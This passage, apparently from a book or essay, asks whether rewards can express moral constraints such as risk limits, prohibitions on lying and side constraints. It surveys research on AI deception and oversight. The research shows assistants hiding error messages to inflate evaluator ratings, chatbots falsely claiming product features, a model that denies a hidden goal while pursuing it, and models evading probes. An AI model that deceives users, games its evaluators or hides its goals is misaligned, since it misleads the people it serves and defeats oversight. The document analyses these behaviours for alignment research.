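The rule is to maximise expected overall value, V, while keeping expected duty value, D, at or above a threshold, t, as in a constrained decision process. In the hospital, D is −1 for each harm and t is −0.01. If V is the robot's reward and policies that roll a die count as acts, the rule selects the quarter policy. Barrington's version also includes the badness of each harm in V, so it combines a limit with a fixed penalty. Duties of different rank require several filters, and so several limits. If no act passes the filter, the theory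 does not yet select an act, just as a constrained problem has no solution when no policy meets the limit.

Filtered maximisation also violates independence. In Barrington's example, the agent may not run more than a 5 per cent risk of killing someone. The first option has a 2 per cent risk and the second a 6 per cent risk, so only the first is permissible. But 2 percentage points of each risk come from the same event, which the agent can't influence. Without that event, the first option has no risk and the second has a risk of just over 4 per cent. Both are then permissible, and the second is better if it avoids a bad enough outcome of another kind. An event that is the same under both options therefore changes which one the agent should choose.

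Barrington claims that the theory satisfies continuity because the agent accepts some risks but not others. The hospital's preferences are a counterexample. If an act is exactly at the limit, any extra risk, however small, moves it from the top of the ranking to below every permitted act.

### The constraint or the axiom

Barrington thinks absolutists should give up independence. If the permissible amount of risk is limited, a risk that both options share uses up part of the allowance, so it affects what else the agent may do.

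Barrington is less comfortable with what randomising allows. Suppose 99 of a gun's 100 chambers are loaded. Pulling the trigger would almost certainly kill the person in front of the gun, so a 1 per cent limit on the risk of killing forbids it, however many other lives it might save. But if the agent tosses seven coins and pulls the trigger only if they all land heads, the risk falls to about 0.8 per cent, which the limit allows. Barrington finds this hard to justify. The hospital's best policy likewise permits an otherwise forbidden trip on a roll of 1.

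The robot's die is easier to defend than the coins or the lottery between cities. It reduces the number of people the robot hurts from 40 per thousand trips to 10, whereas the city lottery reduces the risk to each person without reducing the number of deaths. A hospital that cares about the total therefore has good reason to want the die. If the hospital objects to any trip with a 4 per cent risk, it should limit the risk of each trip after the roll. The robot then always takes the slow route, and a penalty above 100 is enough.

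Huemer disagrees with Barrington and rejects absolute constraints. On his view, if a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with some finite weight W, a violation with probability p should count with weight p × W. W can be very large, so rights and justice would give way only in extreme circumstances. For the robot, this means a fixed penalty per harm, which a reward can fully express.

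Among computer scientists, Bowling and colleagues keep the axioms and conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their definition of a goal. Skalse and Abate accept tasks with limits and strict priorities as legitimate, and argue that designers need special algorithms for them because ordinary rewards aren't expressive enough.

The better choice for a designer depends on where the limit comes from. If a regulator allows one injury per hundred trips, the designer has to meet that number and should solve the constrained problem. If the hospital chose 1 per cent as a rough way of saying that injuries are very bad, the multiplier shows that this choice makes avoiding one injury worth 100 units of reward, or the time saved on 25 fast trips. A hospital that thinks an injury is much worse than that should raise the penalty and send the robot the slow way every time.

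## The seller's lie: ruling out deception

A dealer is selling a used car that was once in a crash. The buyer asks about its history, and they talk. In all four versions below, the buyer then pays $6,000, drives the car home and stays happy with it.

| Version | What the seller says | What the seller believes | What the buyer believes at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sale | "It was in a crash" | Crashed | Crashed |
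| Lie | "It has never crashed" | Crashed | Never crashed |
| Exposed lie | "It has never crashed" | Crashed | Crashed, because a mechanic spotted the repair |
| Honest mistake | "It has never crashed" | Never crashed, because the history report missed it | Never crashed |

If the state records only the price, the owner and the buyer's satisfaction, all four sales end in the same state, so no final-state reward can rank one above another. The dealership's rule is "do not lie", and the seller breaks it in the second and third sales.

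### What the state has to include

Adding the buyer's beliefs at signing separates the honest sale from the lie, but not from the exposed lie, where the buyer also knows about the crash.

With a record of what the seller said and of the car's true history, a per-step reward can penalize a false statement when the seller makes it, whatever the buyer learns later. But a lie and an honest mistake still produce the same record, because they differ only in what the seller believed at the time.

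Whether a false statement is a lie also depends on the speaker's intentions. An actor playing a car dealer says false things without lying to the audience. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. If the state includes the seller's beliefs and intentions, a per-step reward can penalize each lie. A final-state reward is enough if the state also records whether the seller has lied.

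"Do not deceive" is a different rule from "Do not lie". If the seller's lie is exposed before signing, nobody is deceived at signing. But a seller who answers the question about crashes with "it passed its inspection last week" may deceive the buyer with a true statement. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a game character, built to mislead players, that used misdirection instead of fabrication 95.8 per cent of the time, so a penalty for false statements would have missed nearly all of its deception.

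### Two identical transcripts

Suppose the trajectory contains everything a camera and microphone in the showroom pick up, plus the car's true history. The lie and the honest mistake produce the same trajectory, so any trajectory reward gives them the same value. The trajectory leaves out what the seller believed, just as it left out a fact about the floor in the example of the vase that fell in two different houses.

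Equal rewards for two trajectories don't always mean equal rewards for two policies, as the ditch in the lawn showed, but here the policies can tie too. Suppose every car on the lot has been in a crash, but only half the files record it and the other half contain a clean report. The sellers trust the files. An honest seller repeats what is in the file and so reports a crash half the time. A perverse seller always states the opposite of what is in the file and so also reports a crash half the time. If the trajectory leaves out the files, both policies produce the same distribution over trajectories. Every trajectory reward therefore gives them the same expected value, although one seller never lies and the other always does. Even an objective at the fourth level, which can depend on the whole distribution, can't tell them apart.

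A penalty for false statements works better when the files are informative. Suppose the file mentions a crash, the seller is 90 per cent sure the file is right, and denying the crash brings in an extra $500. If each false statement carries a penalty of K, the expected penalty is 0.9K for denying the crash and 0.1K for admitting it. The seller therefore does better by admitting it if the difference, 0.8K, is more than $500, which requires K to be above $625. If the seller is only 55 per cent sure, K has to be above $5,000.

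A large enough penalty for being wrong can make honesty the best policy for a well-informed seller. But the dealership has to find out whether each statement was true. And because the penalty directly enforces a rule against being wrong, the dealership also fines honest sellers who repeat errors in the files.

### Belief and intention as behaviour

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a belief or an intention. Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt proposed definitions in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) that refer only to behaviour. They use *structural causal games*, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions as follows:

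- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.
- An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative.
- Agent S *deceives* agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it.

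The first example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and then an opponent who wants to attack only weak signallers decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but if it retreated, it would be attacked and get only 1.

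A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions for deception:

- The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong. It acts as it would if it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness.
- The signaller intends to prevent the attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would prefer to retreat, for a total of 3.
- The signaller does not believe it is strong, since it would defend whichever type it observed.

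The same test separates the two car sellers. If both see the repair invoice before the buyer arrives, the seller who trusted the clean report changes the answer, while the liar still says the car has never crashed. So belief, in this sense, is a fact about what the seller would say given other evidence, which makes it a property of the policy and not of a single trajectory. The rule about staying able to leave the cellar similarly depended on what would happen if the robot tried the door.

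The definition has some surprising consequences. A seller who never opens the files and tells every buyer that the car is uncrashed doesn't count as believing it, because no evidence would change the answer. If the car did crash, and the seller says this to get the sale, the seller has deceived the buyer. I think that is right. It is odder that a strong signaller who always defends doesn't "believe" it is strong, even though it has seen that it is. This does no harm in the war game, because the opponent's belief is true when the signaller is strong. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also points out that an agent can't intentionally cause what it can't influence. The seller's lie is therefore not deception if the buyer had already chosen the car before asking about crashes.

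Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a check on policies, which they call *shielding*. Whenever the signaller finds a more rewarding policy during training, the program tests it in every possible setting of the game and rejects it if it deceives in any of them. This is a filter followed by maximisation, as in Barrington's theory, except that the filter allows no violations. In both of the games they built, agents learned to deceive without the shield and learned the best non-deceptive policy with it. The method must start from a safe policy, and checking every setting is feasible only in very small games.

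### Leaving out what the lie earned

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) suggest removing the incentive to manipulate instead of trying to detect manipulation. They call part of the state *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate in harmful ways. People's political views are one example, and the buyer's beliefs are another. A *path-specific objective* scores an action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part of the state had developed as it would under some default action.

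Suppose the seller decides what to say about the crash and whether to service the car. The causal diagram has two paths to a sale:

- statement → buyer's belief → sale
- service → condition of the car → sale

A sale is worth 1. The chance of a sale is 0.4 if the buyer knows about the crash and the car is unserviced. A false belief that the car never crashed adds 0.3, and a service adds 0.2. The default action is to admit the crash and skip the service. The path-specific objective therefore holds the buyer's belief at "crashed" when it scores each option:

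| Action | Ordinary expected reward | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the crash | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Admit it and service the car | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Deny the crash | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Deny it and service the car | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Under the ordinary reward, the seller does best by servicing the car and lying. The path-specific objective gives no reward for the lie but still gives full reward for the service. Mathematically, this objective is an ordinary reward in a copy of the environment that has no causal arrow from the statement to the buyer's belief.

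But "deny it and service the car" is tied for first place, so the objective does not express "do not lie". It removes a reason to lie but adds no reason to tell the truth. If explaining the old repair takes up time worth 0.01, lying scores higher. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident.

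An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows how closely the method follows the idea of a constraint on means. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific objective holds the person's position at "on the path", which makes the short way worthless, so the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short way. When the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, its average reward rose to 1.43, because it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

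A seller trained this way would do the same with beliefs. If a buyer already wrongly believes that the car has never crashed, and the objective holds that belief fixed, the seller can profit from the error and has no reason to correct it.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommendation system, treating users' preferences as delicate. The method slowed the drift in those preferences with little loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

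The method also requires someone to draw the diagram and choose the default, which raises the same difficulties as the baselines for side effects. When effects unfold over several steps, the designer can't determine from experiments alone how much of the reward came through each path, and needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

The path-specific objective also removes the incentive for honest influence. A seller gains nothing by truthfully telling the buyer that the engine is new. In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, the signaller can earn a reward only by telling a partner which of three numbers to bet on. One time in ten, it would earn more if the partner bet on the wrong number. With a path-specific objective, the signaller could earn nothing by influencing the partner, so it learned nothing, while the shield blocked only the false reports.

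### Evaluators with partial views

In many applications, the reward comes from people who judge what they can see. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of attempts at a task, a program infers a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the evaluators see only part of each attempt. It assumes that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and prefers the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. The agent then learns to maximise how good its work looks to the evaluators.

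In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can discard error messages, in which case a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and, for illustration, the returns are 10 for a success, −2 for a failure with a visible error, −6 for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt. An evaluator who sees the log left by a hidden failure or no attempt thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, and so values the outcome at −0.6. An assistant that hides errors therefore appears to have an average return of 4.7, but its true average is 2. For an assistant that shows errors, both averages are 4. Training therefore favours hiding errors. If the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above one third, training would favour showing them.

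Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure relative to the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and makes evaluators overestimate its returns more. It shows *overjustification* if it earns less than the best policy but makes evaluators underestimate its returns less. For example, a seller overjustifies by spending an hour showing a buyer service records that the buyer didn't want to read.

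They prove that if what the evaluator sees depends deterministically on the state, and training settles on a policy that is not truly optimal while the truly best policy does not look optimal, the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. The argument is short. For any policy,

apparent return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. The right side must be larger too, which requires a bigger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

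Neither definition refers to what the agent believes or intends. An assistant that lost the error messages through a bug could therefore count as deceptively inflating its results. The definitions are reasonable if the purpose is to find out when feedback goes wrong, but they don't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

Knowing exactly what evaluators believe doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the evaluators' choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. Many reward functions fit those choices equally well, and some favour hiding errors. In four small tests, a method that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The standard method never found it. *Modeling Human Beliefs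 about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach, but its guarantee holds only if the designer's model covers the evaluators' actual beliefs.

Another response is to let evaluators see more of the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots with simulated customers who could not see the product details. When the customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. When the customers rated it after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, and the value of purchases rose.

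Including buyers' later ratings extends the final state and discourages lies that buyers come to regret. The buyer of the crashed car never regrets the purchase, so later ratings would not discourage that lie.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, instead add a monitor that reads the whole interaction. The monitor earns a reward for exposing deception, and a separate verifier checks its accusations and penalizes the agent for those it confirms. They prove that the agent doesn't deceive in any equilibrium if the verifier is perfect and the penalties are larger than the gains from fooling the evaluator. In tests on small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing by 26 per cent more than the best alternative. It raised success without deception on a shopping task by 39.8 per cent.

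The monitor can catch an assistant that reads "crashed" in a database and tells the customer "never crashed". But even the perfect verifier in the proof can detect deception only when the trajectory contains evidence of it, because it must give identical transcripts the same verdict.

### Measuring what the speaker believes

The MASK benchmark shows why a test for lying must measure belief separately. Ren and colleagues wrote about 1,500 prompts that put a language model under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement. They then asked the same model about the same fact three times without the pressure, and added indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They counted a statement as a lie only if the model's answers without pressure were consistent and the statement contradicted them. Among ten leading models from early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent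 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2.

Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60). A test that only compared statements with the facts would have confused accuracy with honesty. The MASK score also depends on several conversations with the same model, so it can measure something that no single transcript contains.

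A model's answer to a neutral question can differ from what it believed under pressure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models often take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The pressure may therefore have changed the model's belief instead of causing it to lie. How firmly a model commits to an answer is also an unreliable guide to what it believes. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), models told to give false answers rated them as very unlikely to be true, at 0.050 to 0.115 on average, but their commitment to defending those answers was between 0.212 and 0.521.

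Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it believes the opposite of what it says, because it may only have learned to produce certain words. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found little evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of trained "liars". They then built 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Three detectors based on the models' internal activity or word probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs readable there. They acknowledge that proving a model holds the contrary belief is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test on lies that somebody can detect in some setting.

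*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a close experimental counterpart to the case of the two transcripts. Two models both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue it, so the same denial was a lie from that model and honest from the other. With the written reasoning removed, the lie could not be distinguished from the honest denial by the text alone. A *probe*, a small classifier run on a model's internal activity, ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5 per cent of the time.

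For five of the eight trained models in the study, the corresponding figure was between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent, but for one trained to underperform at mathematics it was 63 per cent. Hollinsworth and colleagues give evidence that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal in that setting, in which case its denials aren't lies.

Another of the models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal. The probe flagged 94 per cent of these denials to business customers but only 2 per cent to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona free users talk to may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, even knowing which model is speaking isn't enough to identify a lie, because what the model believes also depends on which kind of customer it is talking to.

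If a probe like this were reliable, a designer could add its reading to the trajectory and use a per-step reward to penalize the lie but not an honest mistake. However, a model trained on that reward could also earn more by changing what the probe reads while continuing to lie. Penalizing a model's written reasoning carries the same risk.

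## The best chair: outcomes that include how they came about

A guest at a garden party sees that one chair is far more comfortable than the others. The guest would be delighted if the host led them to it, but will not walk over and take it. Both routes end with the guest in the best chair, so a ranking of who sits where cannot explain why the guest welcomes one and avoids the other. Everything that matters here can be observed, unlike the seller's beliefs. The economist Amartya Sen used the example in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) to argue that people often care about how a choice is made as well as its result.

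### Two kinds of outcome

Sen calls the final seating arrangement the *culmination outcome*. The *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process that led to it, such as who chose and what they chose from. *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2021) quotes a later example of Sen's, in which a presidential candidate wants to win an election and "to win it fairly". A fair victory and a stolen one have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

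On this account the guest is still maximising, and ranks "best chair, host's choice" first, "ordinary chair, own choice" second and "best chair, own choice" last. Qizilbash uses "narrow consequentialism" for views on which only culmination outcomes matter, and "broad consequentialism" for views on which comprehensive outcomes matter. Whether the guest judges by outcomes therefore depends on what counts as an outcome.

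Culmination outcomes correspond roughly to final states, and comprehensive outcomes to trajectories. But a trajectory contains only what happened, while a comprehensive outcome also includes what the person could have done instead. This difference matters in Sen's work on *capability*, where how well off people are depends partly on what they are able to do and be. As Qizilbash explains, a person who is fasting differs in capability from one who is starving, even if both are equally undernourished. The two can have identical trajectories if the state describes their bodies but not whether they could get food. The rule about staying able to leave the cellar had the same problem.

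In the chair example, whether a reward can express the constraint also depends on what the state includes. If the state includes whether the host has offered the chair, a per-step reward can penalize sitting in it without an offer. If the state includes only which chairs are free, sitting with an offer and sitting without one are the same action in the same state, so even a trajectory reward cannot distinguish them.

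A guest might leave the best chair free only because the others would think them greedy for taking it. The other guests' opinion is then part of the final state, so a final-state reward can depend on it. But that guest would take the chair whenever nobody was looking, and Sen's point applies to a guest who would still leave it free.

### The last mango

In another of Sen's examples, a person prefers mangoes to apples but will not take the last mango. Suppose the basket always has plenty of apples, and the person likes red and yellow mangoes equally.

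| Mangoes in the basket | What the person may take | What the person takes |
|---|---|---|
| Red | An apple | An apple |
| Yellow | An apple | An apple |
| Red and yellow | Anything | Either mango |

No fixed ranking of the fruit in the person's hand produces all three rows. The first row requires ranking an apple above the red mango, and the second requires ranking it above the yellow one. The third basket also contains apples, so under that ranking the person would take an apple there too.

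The first and third rows already conflict, since the person is willing to take the red mango from a basket that also contains apples. If the person always took the yellow mango from the third basket, the order "yellow mango, apple, red mango" would fit both rows, and only then would the second row be needed to show a conflict.

Preferences like these are *menu-dependent*, since the ranking of two options changes with what else is on offer. They violate what Sen calls basic contraction consistency, which requires that a best choice from a large menu remain a best choice from any smaller menu that contains it. The red mango is a best choice when both mangoes are there, but not when the yellow one is gone.

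### Sen's two theorems

Sen formally describes someone who obeys a rule while pursuing their own preferences. Let S be the menu. The *permissibility function* K gives K(S), the part of the menu that the rule permits. The person chooses the best option in K(S) according to an ordinary ranking R, which in this example puts mangoes above apples whatever the basket contains. As in Barrington's theory, the person filters the options and then maximises, but Sen's filter can forbid an option in one menu and permit it in another.

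Theorem 6.1 concerns one menu at a time. As long as the rule permits something in S, there is a preference over the whole of S that leads to the same choices as the rule and R together. Sen calls it an "as if" preference, because the person acts as if they held it. The proof constructs it:

- Put every permitted option above every forbidden one.
- Keep the permitted options in the order that R gives them.

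Every permitted option beats every forbidden one, so an option is a best choice exactly when it is permitted and no other permitted option is better according to R. When the red mango is the only mango in the basket, the as-if preference ranks apples above it. When the basket has both mangoes, the as-if preference is just R.

Theorem 6.2 shows that for some permissibility functions, no single menu-independent preference does this for every menu. The fruit table is an example. The argument compares options only in pairs, so it holds even if the preference isn't transitive.

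Many rules don't have this problem. If the person never took mangoes, the single ranking "apples above mangoes" would reproduce the rule in every basket. More generally, if a rule forbids the same options in every menu and always leaves at least one permitted option, a single as-if preference can rank everything permitted above everything forbidden. The problem can arise only when a rule permits an option in one menu and forbids it in another.

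### What the reward has to see

In a decision process, the state determines which actions are available, so it can tell the reward what the menu is. A per-step reward on states and actions can therefore use a different as-if preference in each state:

| State | Reward for taking a mango | Reward for taking an apple |
|---|---|---|
| Two mangoes in the basket | 2 | 1 |
| One mango in the basket | 0 | 1 |

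The rule for the buyer with two suppliers required a record of an earlier purchase, but this rule depends only on the current basket. The state must include the number of mangoes. If it records only that the basket contains "some mangoes and some apples", the two rows merge, and the reward can't distinguish the last mango from any other.

A final-state reward fails if the last state shows only which fruit the person is holding. Let m be the reward for ending with a mango and a the reward for ending with an apple, and suppose the basket has one mango on half of all days and two on the rest. The polite policy ends with each fruit half the time, so its expected reward is (m + a)/2. Always taking a mango earns m and always taking an apple earns a, so the polite policy can't beat both. It also ties with the perverse policy of taking a mango only when it is the last one.

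The result changes if the last state also shows what remains in the basket, because that reveals what the menu was. The designer can then give a reward of 2 for holding a mango with another still in the basket, 1 for holding an apple, and 0 for holding a mango with none left. As with the trampled grass, this works only if nobody else changes the evidence before the end, for example by taking the second mango or refilling the basket.

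The final state sometimes shows which options were available because it includes what another person received. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes an example from Sen's earlier work in which a friend offers a guest two desserts and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple and, out of politeness, a small apple over a big one. No reward that depends only on the guest's dessert can fit all three choices, because it would have to rank the big apple above the orange, the orange above the small apple, and the small apple above the big apple. But if the final state includes both people's desserts, the three menus lead to six different states, two for each menu. A final-state reward can then give 1 to the three states the guest would choose and 0 to the other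 three.

Qizilbash adapts another of Sen's examples, in which the outcome contains evidence about the process. It relies on the common belief that women have a biological advantage in life expectancy. In one society nobody discriminates, and a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71. In the other, discrimination against the woman shortens her life expectancy, and both can expect to live 74 years. The total is 148 years in both societies, so someone who values equality and looks only at the total and its distribution prefers the second. Someone who also cares about fair treatment may prefer the first.

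A final-state reward could produce that preference by favouring a gap of six years. This would work only while a gap of that size indicated fair treatment. If a new drug for men closed the biological gap, the same reward would favour restoring it, for example by withholding the drug.

### Penalty or bonus

Theorem 6.1 constructs a separate preference for each menu and does not compare one menu with another. An agent that can influence which menu it faces needs that comparison too. The table above penalizes taking the last mango, but the designer could get the same choice from each basket by giving a bonus for leaving it:

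| State and action | With a penalty | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Two mangoes, takes a mango | 2 | 2 |
| Two mangoes, takes an apple | 1 | 1 |
| One mango, takes the mango | 0 | 2 |
| One mango, takes an apple | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the agent can hide one of two mangoes before it chooses, without losing any reward. With the bonus, its best option is to hide a mango and then take an apple, which earns 3 instead of the 2 it would get for taking a mango. With the penalty, hiding a mango and taking an apple earns only 1, so the agent doesn't hide one. The penalty also preserves the original value of the constrained choice. In the original ranking, an apple is worth 1 and a mango 2, so a person who must leave the last mango and takes an apple gets 1.

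An agent may still find a way around a rule that carries a penalty. Suppose that in the garden, sitting in the best chair at the host's invitation earns 3, taking an ordinary chair earns 2, and taking the best chair uninvited earns 0. The agent then has a reason to complain about its back until the host offers the best chair. If the owner thinks that is rude too, the designer has to add a rule about hinting.

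The designer can also implement K by removing "take a mango" from the list of actions whenever one mango is left, instead of choosing reward values. The agent then leaves the last mango no matter how much it is worth, whereas a fixed penalty fails to deter the agent once the mango is valuable enough. Removing the action is closer to Nozick's side constraint, but it isn't a reward.

### When two outcomes count as different

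A designer can also restore a fixed ranking by describing the outcomes in more detail. The person then ranks "a mango with another left" first, "an apple" second and "the last mango" third. But without limits on redescription, any set of choices could count as consistent. The philosopher John Broome proposed limits in *Weighing Goods* (1991).

Mamou describes Broome's example of Maurice, whose choices form a cycle: he chooses staying at home over a trip to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. If those are two different outcomes, the cycle disappears. He ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

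Broome suggests two ways to decide whether Maurice may do this. Under the *principle of individuation*, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the *requirement of indifference*, Maurice may distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but he must be indifferent between any two whose differences don't make it rational to prefer one to the other. Both tests depend on whether the fear of looking like a coward is a good enough reason to prefer one outcome to another.

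Whether a mango is the last one is a relevant difference between outcomes, because taking the last one leaves the next guest without a mango, but the colour of the basket would not be. A designer can apply the principle of individuation by leaving the colour out of the state. Under the requirement of indifference, the colour can stay in the state, but the reward must not depend on it. This requirement suits robots better, since a camera records the colour whether or not anyone cares about it.

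The wording of a choice is a harder case for anyone who wants to accept every redescription. Mamou discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most people choose a programme that saves 200 for certain over a gamble with a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. But most choose the gamble when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, and the gamble as a one in three chance that nobody dies and a two in three chance that all 600 do. The options are the same both times if only the number of deaths matters. Adding "described as saved" and "described as dying" to the outcomes would make the choices consistent, but it is hard to see why the wording should give anyone a reason to prefer the gamble.

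Mamou argues that decision theory can't determine which description is right. It assumes the description already includes everything the person cares about and checks whether the preferences are consistent. An inconsistency could therefore mean the person is irrational or the description is incomplete. Likewise, when Abel and colleagues' linear program finds no reward for a task, the designer has to decide whether the state leaves something out or their own demand is unreasonable, like treating the same deaths differently when the wording changes.

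### Choices nobody can face

Asking people to compare the finer outcomes doesn't fully settle the matter. James Dreier proposed in 1996 that Maurice's choices are rational if he really cares about how each option relates to its alternative. One sign of this would be that he prefers "staying at home instead of going to Rome" to mountaineering. But nobody can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning down mountaineering rather than Rome.

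Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing and Rome, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. For her, the outcome to split is Rome, according to whether she could have stayed at home, and she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home whatever the alternative was. She fails Dreier's test, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell which of the two outcomes to split, just as someone who saw only choices from a fixed basket could not tell a penalty for taking the last mango from a bonus for leaving it.

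Detailed outcomes cause a related difficulty in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Savage's outcomes have to include every feature that affects their value, which can include a safe option the person turned down. But the theory also requires the person to rank every possible act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. If "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the person has to rank an act that produces it when the weather is cold. In the fruit basket example, the person would have to rank an act of taking "the last mango" from a basket that holds two.

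A designer who writes a per-step reward by hand avoids this, since the reward needs numbers only for the actions possible in each state. But people's choices at a single basket don't show the designer how "the last mango" compares with "a mango with another left", because no single basket offers both.

### Acting as if

Sen warned against treating an as-if preference as a real one. The as-if preference is a construction that reproduces the rule's effect, and a demanding rule can lead someone to a result they do not want at all. The person who leaves the last mango still wants it, and would be pleased if somebody else insisted they take it.

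This matters if a program infers what people want from what they choose. Suppose a household assistant sees the person take an apple whenever only one mango is left. It could conclude that the person prefers apples on those days, and bring an apple when it chooses for them. More such observations would not correct the mistake, because the person does the choosing in all of them. The assistant would have to ask, or see how the person reacts when the host hands them the last mango.

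## The broken promise: prohibitions versus minimising violations

Abe has made a promise. If he keeps it, Bert and Carl will each break a promise that matters just as much, and he can stop them only by breaking his own. According to common morality, he should keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses this case to show that the badness of broken promises cannot explain the rule against breaking them, because two broken promises are worse than one.

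A reward has the same problem. If each broken promise subtracts 1, Abe gets −2 by keeping his word and −1 by breaking it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 multiplies both totals but doesn't change their order. Recording the whole trajectory helped with the trampled grass, but it isn't enough here. A trajectory reward can depend on who broke which promise, but if it subtracts the same amount for each, Abe still scores higher by breaking his.

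Robert Nozick contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", as Brown explains in *Consequentialize This* (2011). The latter keeps the structure of utilitarianism but minimises violations of rights instead of maximising happiness. It requires a person to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing two, whereas a side constraint against killing forbids killing the one.

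### One ranking for everyone

A designer could subtract 3 for each promise Abe breaks and 1 for each promise anyone else breaks. Abe then gets −2 by keeping his word and −3 by breaking it, so the reward correctly favours keeping it. But suppose Bert has the same reward and can stop Abe from breaking a promise only by breaking one of his own. Bert gets −1 by breaking it and −3 by keeping it, so the reward favours the wrong act.

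Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, proves that no shared ranking of outcomes can reproduce a constraint against murder in every case. Suppose that if Mary does not commit a murder, John will, and if John does not, Mary will. The constraint forbids both murders. Suppose also that people ought to do whatever has the better outcome. If "Mary murders" is better than "John murders", Mary ought to murder, and if it is worse, John ought to. If the two are equally good, neither has to refrain. The proof does not depend on what makes an outcome good, so it applies to any trajectory reward that Mary and John share. Separate rewards that penalize each of them only for their own murders give both a reason to refrain.

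### Lying now to avoid two lies later

The same conflict can arise between one agent's acts at different times. Suppose an assistant that answers questions from a shop's customers gets a reward of −10 for every lie. A customer asks why a parcel is late. If the assistant lies, the customer will go away satisfied. If it tells the truth, the customer will return tomorrow with two more questions, and the assistant expects to answer both with lies. Lying now gives a total reward of −10 and telling the truth gives −20, so the assistant lies.

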